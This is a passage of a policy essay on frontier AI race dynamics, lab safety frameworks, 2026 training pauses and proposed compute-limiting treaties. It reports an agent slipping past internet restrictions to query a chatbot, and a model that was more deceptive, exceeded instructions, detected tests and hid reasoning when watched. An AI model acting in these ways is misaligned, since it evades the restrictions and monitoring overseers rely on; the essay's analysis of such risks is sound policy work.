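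The accord doesn't bind anyone, either, though Trump called it morally binding. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies notes that the signatories only "believe" they "should" set up the controls. They don't use "will" until the end, where they promise to meet regularly.

The agreement could gain some force in one way, because a company that advertises its compliance and doesn't comply may be deceiving its customers. California is already suing OpenAI partly over safety assurances that the state says were misleading. The risk of such a suit gives signatories a reason to keep their word, but also a reason to say as little as possible about what they are doing.

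### Amodei's case for staying in the race

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, starts from the claim that the chance of disaster from AI depends on who builds it and how. Amodei concludes that a careful company at the frontier can lower the risk for everyone by publishing safety methods that others adopt and by making good practice a way to compete for staff and customers. He calls this a "race to the top". He doesn't argue that Anthropic may be reckless because others are.

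His example is recruitment. When new employees choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This works best for the leading company, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states mustn't build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed development could be safe.

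The argument about authoritarian states is a stronger reason for a country to keep scaling than for a company. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by two months and the best Chinese developer by nine. If Anthropic stopped, the United States would still be seven months ahead. Amodei's case for Anthropic being at the frontier therefore depends on the race to the top working.

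There is some evidence that rivals follow a company's good example. Amodei proposed in September that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and committed Anthropic to it. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made the same commitment. But if a company also speeds everyone up, its example has to reduce risk enough to make up for the lost time. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a company that brings dangerous systems forward by one year must cut the whole industry's risk by 10% just to offset the delay it removed. If research removes half the risk each year, the company must cut it by 50%. Amodei also wrote in September that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the danger, which suggests he believes something nearer the higher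 figure. If so, it is harder to defend a strategy that shortens the time available.

Mowshowitz makes a related objection in his reply on thezvi to the November essay. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. He thinks that's a poor trade if even Anthropic's "top" is inadequate, particularly as Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place. He also finds no explanation of how Anthropic would notice that it could no longer build AI safely, or why it would then stop. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party, including China, joined it. That's a fair question, because two of Amodei's three reasons would still apply to such a pause, and a reader can't tell how much weight he gives them.

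### What Anthropic has bound itself to

The September essay sets out three steps: companies admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it has started to. Mowshowitz says evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have so far had less access than employees, because both companies have intellectual property to protect.

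By November, Anthropic had gone further. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" for such a close race. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead over China of six to twelve months.

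Anthropic also waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier work on later models, except for safety work, so that people have time to study it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of every company. The company's own wait is roughly a fifth of that. The gap is a rough measure of how much competition influences even a company that says it puts caution first.

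### What the safety policies say about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area such as hacking or biology. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* reports that the company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, admit publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that this didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

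Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction. In 2023 the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. A later version allowed it to lower the required safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without them, since Anthropic would then add little to the danger. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if rivals did not, and kept a commitment to delay mainly for cases where it led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

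All three companies assume that one more dangerous system hardly matters once somebody has released the first. That is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If a rival's model already tells anyone who asks how to make a nerve agent, a second model that does the same adds little risk. It is a bad assumption about loss of control, because each system can escape separately. If two companies each train a system with an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 10%.

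OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival doesn't help much, because the standard depends on how careless the rival is. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and the rival's rate 2, OpenAI could lower its own to 3 and still keep its promise. Google could then cite OpenAI to justify weakening its own safeguards. Each company also decides for itself whether its conditions have been met, with little reliable information about what the others are doing.

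### What the pauses show

Companies have in fact stopped for a while, several times in 2026, without any agreement that their rivals would do the same.

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
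| Soon after it announced the September pause | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Canceled |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI paused in August in response to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. It used the time to isolate its test environments and monitor its models more closely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to research, and says the monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covered. The September pause began after an agent found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor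 and more likely to exceed its instructions.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents all this as deliberate pacing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company says it stopped despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards.

So the claim that no company can stop alone and stay competitive is false for pauses of a few weeks. OpenAI stopped twice in two months and is still one of the leaders, even though not all its rivals waited. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Nobody has tested whether a company could stop for six months. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) adds that pauses will set companies back further as AI takes over more of the research, because competitors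 could then make several months' worth of progress during a month's pause.

Rodriguez also reports that, in the Astra case, outside testers found that the model could tell it was being tested about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company was willing to stop when its systems leaked, but less willing to stop because nobody could show that the model was safe, which is the harder case and probably the more important one.

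Altman has said that safety measures will slow progress and that "pacing will be well worth this cost". He also thinks companies shouldn't wait for a law or a regulatory exemption before strengthening their safeguards, according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*. If he means it, competition can at most excuse OpenAI for moving faster than it would like, not for skipping precautions.

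### Leaving

Some people have concluded that the careful choice is to stop taking part. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

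If companies change their practices because a few candidates turn them down, as Amodei's account of recruitment suggests, they should also notice when respected researchers resign and say why. That is hard to reconcile with the usual reply that less cautious people will replace the cautious people who leave, though the reply may be true of an ordinary programmer. Coxon's resignation got more public attention than most safety papers ever do. But a person can resign only once, and 546 Anthropic employees signed the July statement while still working there. An employee who stays has a much better case if something specific would make him or her leave, such as a training run that goes ahead after the evaluators object.

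### Is the talk of slowing down self-interested?

Others don't believe the companies. In June, when Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that it wasn't "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*). By September, some readers were calling Amodei's essay marketing for Anthropic's coming stock market listing. Alberto reports this reading but doesn't rely on it. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, argued that if only large companies could afford to follow the rules, they could write them and shut everyone else out. In Beijing, the Global Times called the September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep the United States dominant.

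These suspicions have some basis. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, and a limit that froze every developer at its current level would preserve their lead. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls on China alongside the slowdown. But the suspicions fit some of the proposals better than others. Anthropic can afford a rule that makes every developer hire auditors far more easily than a startup can. A waiting period before a new model may be used to help build the next one would instead slow the leaders most, because for now they have the most capable models. A company that delays its own pretraining by six weeks while Google keeps releasing models probably isn't trying to protect its market share, unless it expects to gain more from the publicity than it loses from the delay.

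Not every supporter of a slowdown is a shareholder. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, both critics of the technology industry, have a bill to ban superintelligent AI outright, and that Casar thinks Amodei's plan doesn't go far enough.

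## What agreements are proposed, and what should a state do until one exists?

Researchers have already drafted agreements that governments could use to limit training compute. The strictest is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and forbid research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People could still use existing models, and developers could still build specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

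Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that each government regulate its own developers, at first by requiring a risk assessment before a frontier training run, and later perhaps by approving or refusing the run. An International AI Agency would check that national rules met a common standard and help its members share the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules. The proposal sets no ceiling on compute.

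In *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario, the AI Futures Project recommends a course it calls Plan A. The research group is led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause work on new models while people keep using the existing ones, and most countries join by 2030. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, developers may then build AI that matches the best human experts, but nothing more capable until researchers can reliably train honest systems and check that they are safe. The rules relax from 2040. All AI research is public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

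| | MIRI's agreement | Belfield's agency and chip treaty | Plan A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it forbids | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Frontier runs that break certified national rules | New models during the pause, then AI above an agreed capability; secret research throughout |
| Who inspects | A joint technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | National regulators, with the agency checking them | Each country regulates its own companies, and the others verify |
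| What a cheat faces | Diplomacy, then sanctions, then sabotage or force | Loss of access to advanced chips | Destruction of its new computing capacity |
| States outside | Export controls and pressure to join | No advanced chips | They can join later; the plan expects covert projects to fall behind |

### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

*How to Catch a GPU* compares MIRI's limits with those in three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

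| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | License or monitor above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP per second) | License or monitor above (FLOP per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 10^24 | 10^22 | None | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

The proposals differ less in practice than they appear to. MIRI's draft would ban a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but even the two loosest proposals would require the developer to get a license, which a strict authority could refuse.

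Most of the remaining difference comes from the safety margin each proposal leaves, since nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. MIRI's draft leaves a wide margin because a mistake might be irreversible. Its cap is a little below the compute used to train some capable 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). MIRI also expects better methods to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP considerably more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

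At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Rahman uses, progress would make up for a thousandfold difference in compute in a little over six years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says the rate may now be tenfold a year or more, which would shorten this to three years at most. MIRI's draft therefore starts with a low cap and restricts research. Companies would accept a cap of 10^27 more readily, but it would soon have to be lowered. If informal estimates are right that the largest runs of 2026 slightly exceeded 10^27, even that cap would already stop developers from going further.

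The limits on speed give inspectors time to react. A cluster held to 10^19 FLOP per second would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while one running at 10^20 could get there in about four months.

### Cheats and outsiders

MIRI's draft depends on covering the whole world. MIRI estimates that if only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both halted, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. The draft's supporters expect that the two governments could persuade nearly every other country to join, partly by offering security and access to AI infrastructure. Holdouts would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the parties could escalate as far as the attacks that Article XII allows. MIRI's proposal is the only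 one of the eight compared in *How to Catch a GPU* that would also restrict outsiders' access to cloud computing. Without that restriction, a country could get around the export controls by renting chips.

Belfield relies on a gentler threat, denying chip imports. It could work because so few companies make advanced chips. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three suppliers, whereas the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. China might even find certification attractive, since it could give China access to chips that the United States now refuses to sell it. But denying imports puts little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and less and less on China as its own industry grows. A country could also stockpile chips and then ignore the agency, because the chips would keep working.

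Plan A is designed to keep the United States or China from using a pause to prepare a sprint, the way the Soviet Union used the nuclear testing moratorium to prepare new tests. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centers, or the two could build them in exposed places, with American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could destroy the other's new compute without killing anyone, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

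The idea is ingenious, but being able to switch off each other's data centers would give both governments a great deal of power over each other's economies. In the scenario, AI does about 85% of the world's work by 2035. A government might threaten to use the switches during a crisis over Taiwan, and a hacker who got control of them could use them at any time. The switches would be much safer early in the agreement, before hospitals and factories came to depend on AI.

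### Would a treaty freeze progress?

MIRI admits that its agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, possibly for decades. It thinks a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The halt could end once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems (getting AI to do what people intend) and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The proposal sets no numerical threshold for either condition and doesn't say who would decide whether it had been met. The restrictions could therefore outlast the danger, which would be a serious harm if, as Bostrom argues, advanced AI could save millions of lives a year.

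The objection is weaker against Plan A. According to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, development stops for only a couple of years, and existing models are good enough to support years of innovation in the meantime. The scenario's later growth rate of around 100% a year is speculative. But even without new models, a country can get a lot more out of the ones it has by learning to use them and building data centers.

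### Which country ends up second?

An agreement also has to settle the balance between the United States and China, and Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Plan A fails to do this. It would give China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Beijing would have good reason to sign on those terms, but Washington would have equally good reason to refuse. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspections can't resolve this, because the two sides want different outcomes as well as distrusting each other.

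MIRI's draft has the same difficulty, and it lists the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. An equal cap on training might be a partial compromise. American companies would lose most of their technical advantage, since their new models would be no more capable than Chinese ones, but they would keep much of their commercial advantage because they would still have far more chips for serving customers. It is unclear whether either government would accept this.

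### Abuse of central power

Enforcing a ban on research requires monitoring researchers. Article IX of MIRI's draft agreement, from *If Anyone Builds It*, would allow inspectors to interview people who had worked on forbidden topics, monitor their employment and whereabouts, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. MIRI thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. A government could use a list of these people to target computer scientists who criticize it.

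MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. It suggests narrow powers, multinational control and openness as safeguards. The danger of the present course is a good reason to prefer the treaty to a race, but it doesn't show that a treaty needs to track people's movements. Plan A tries to make research visible by publishing it, and has no single global regulator. MIRI's Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China as members, and until they admitted others, only they could change the rules that a scientist in Brazil or Kenya would live under.

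### Verification research and a register of chips

MIRI concedes that nobody has the political will for its agreement yet and suggests building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. A state that keeps scaling in the meantime can make a later agreement easier or harder. Funding verification research is the clearest way to make it easier. In an August 2026 report, IFP made 23 recommendations to the US government, six of them on verification. IFP says barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification, by some optimistic measures. It proposes a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists that would give researchers chips to experiment on, offer prizes and build a data center whose work outsiders could fully check.

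In one of the prize contests, each team would get a small cluster of AI chips, sign a mock agreement about what it may compute, and install its own verification equipment. Teams could then win money by breaking the agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken it. This would test the equipment against people who have a reason to defeat it, which laboratory trials seldom do.

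Verification would cost little compared with the data centers themselves. Rodriguez and Cox, in their notes to a podcast about Plan A, estimate that the plan's version of verification would need less than $10 billion of initial hardware and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. IFP also warns that unless the technology improves, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing", because governments would have to shut down whatever they couldn't check. The main danger is that a government might keep doing research instead of holding talks, since there is always another device to test. IFP therefore wants Washington to use its new dialogue with Beijing to discuss which devices each would accept.

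A register of chips is more urgent than any new device, because inspectors will later have to find any chip sold this year without a record. IFP proposes that the US Commerce Department keep a register using manufacturers' sales data, and Belfield makes one the first phase of the chip treaty. China could keep a register of the chips Huawei makes. Building a large secret data center would do the most to prevent an agreement. MIRI thinks no state has one yet, but if the US or China were caught with one, the other would find it hard to believe there weren't more.

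### Transparency

Governments can also require developers to disclose more. IFP wants companies to publish how much of their research is now done by AI, how they divide their compute, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. Congress would make only some disclosures compulsory, mainly those on risk management and incidents. According to IFP, the laws in California and New York wouldn't have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack.

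Disclosures like these help an agreement, because a rival that knows roughly what American companies are doing depends less on its spies and inspectors. But in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more risks when it learns that its rival is close behind. Publishing training methods would also help the rival catch up, so the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends total openness about research only as part of an international deal. A country can more safely disclose incidents, safety methods and the size of training runs without a deal.

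### Pacing at home

A government can slow its own developers without a treaty. The AI Futures Project describes four ways for the United States to do it:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies could use all their compute to serve customers and none to improve their models.
- **Shares of compute.** At least 70% would serve outside customers and 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes, which leaves 5% for building more capable models.
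- **Older assistants.** Companies could automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum.

Under the second option, regulators can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. The requirement to publish addresses this problem, because a company has little reason to present capabilities research as safety research if its competitors can read the results.

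The fourth option targets the danger most directly. In the group's worked example, a race at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and domestic pacing lowers that to about 40%. Much of the risk could therefore remain when one country paces itself but still tries to stay ahead of another. With three companies, the risk limit works out at roughly 1% a month for each, whereas American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

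How long the United States could keep this up depends, as in Gan's model, on how much China learns by following it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without American models, data and ideas. It concludes that limits on compute would probably shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

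The strictest limits might sacrifice more than that. ChinaTalk says the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. If the American companies could use only 5% of theirs to build more capable models, they would have 0.8 times as much for that work as the Chinese companies have in total. The Chinese companies also use compute to serve customers, so the American companies might still be slightly ahead in research compute, but they would have lost most of their advantage. A government that expected to pace for more than a few months would have to choose milder limits.

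ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make companies wait longer before releasing a model. This would probably preserve the lead, since Chinese developers would also have to wait longer for new models to copy. But it wouldn't slow work inside the companies, so it would do little to reduce the danger of losing control during training.

Domestic pacing keeps an agreement possible. Auditors would learn how to check compute shares, China might follow the example, and the United States could speed up again if China didn't. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing could gain at most a year or so, compared with years or decades for an international deal.

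IFP's version is more cautious. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous, and would push companies to move people and compute into safety or commercial products only if someone did that research. This would do little harm if the danger never appeared. But IFP leaves officials to set the thresholds for what is too dangerous, and the policy slows nobody down until they do.

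### Using the lead

IFP also wants the United States to widen its lead over China so that it can take more care. It estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI compute and is about eight months ahead. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the compute advantage to well over a hundredfold, and stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models could add about seven months to the lead. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years.

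Protecting models from theft is worth doing with or without a treaty, and it deprives China of nothing it has a right to. Chip controls are a more doubtful way to prepare for a deal. They gain time, but they also give Beijing a reason to build an independent chip industry, which would make a register of chips much harder to keep than it is while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all of them. IFP proposes restricting chipmaking equipment as well, which would slow China's industry but would also confirm Beijing's suspicions. A longer lead keeps an agreement possible only if the leading state says what it would trade that lead for.

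*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes a similar proposal. It argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to slow China's progress by restricting its access to chips unless it agrees to a deal that slows both countries.

A threat like this can work only if China can avoid the restriction by agreeing to something. The rule Washington issued just before the Shenzhen meeting gave China no such option. It targeted foreign data centers that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and required licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It was partly meant to calm an outcry over chips Nvidia had sold to firms suspected of passing them on to China, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's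 spygate*. The rule hurt, since an index of Chinese technology shares fell 13% in two weeks, as Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reported. But the United States got no limit on Chinese training in return. It could still offer to relax the rule in exchange for one.

Chips provide limited leverage. Trump backed down in 2025 after China retaliated effectively in a trade war, according to GZERO Media. When Washington began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip for a 25% cut of the revenue, Beijing indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances, according to Esposito and Sergi (2026) in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*. They also describe the AI Overwatch Act, a bill in Congress that would require the government to refuse exports of anything more powerful than the H200. IFP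 supports the bill and also wants more leverage over China, but a president can't bargain with a restriction that the law forbids him to lift. If Congress passes the bill, it should let the president relax the controls as part of a verified agreement.

### How to recognize good faith

International law asks for fairly little. In 1969, in a dispute over the North Sea seabed, the International Court of Justice said that negotiations must be meaningful, which they aren't if a party insists on its own position without considering any change to it. A government can meet that standard with patient diplomats and no intention of signing. Actions that would cost a bluffer more than a sincere negotiator are better evidence:

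- It publishes an offer that includes a limit in FLOP, a plan for inspections and a starting date, and says what it would give in return.
- It opens one of its own large data centers to the inspections it wants its rival to accept.
- It registers its own chips before anyone compels it to, and gives its rival at least a total for those that its army and intelligence agencies use.
- It postpones a particular training run for a fixed time and says what response would make it wait longer.

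The last of these resembles Kennedy's conditional promise on atmospheric tests, but a rival would find it harder to check. It would therefore be more convincing if outside inspectors could confirm that the chips were doing something else. By early December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly done any of the four.

Some behavior should count against a government even while it negotiates, such as buying chips during a pause far faster than its customers need them, demanding full inspections before it will discuss any limit, or asking for stricter verification each time its rival accepts the previous demand. A government can guard against that last suspicion by stating at the start how large a hidden training run it could tolerate and how quickly it would need to know about one.
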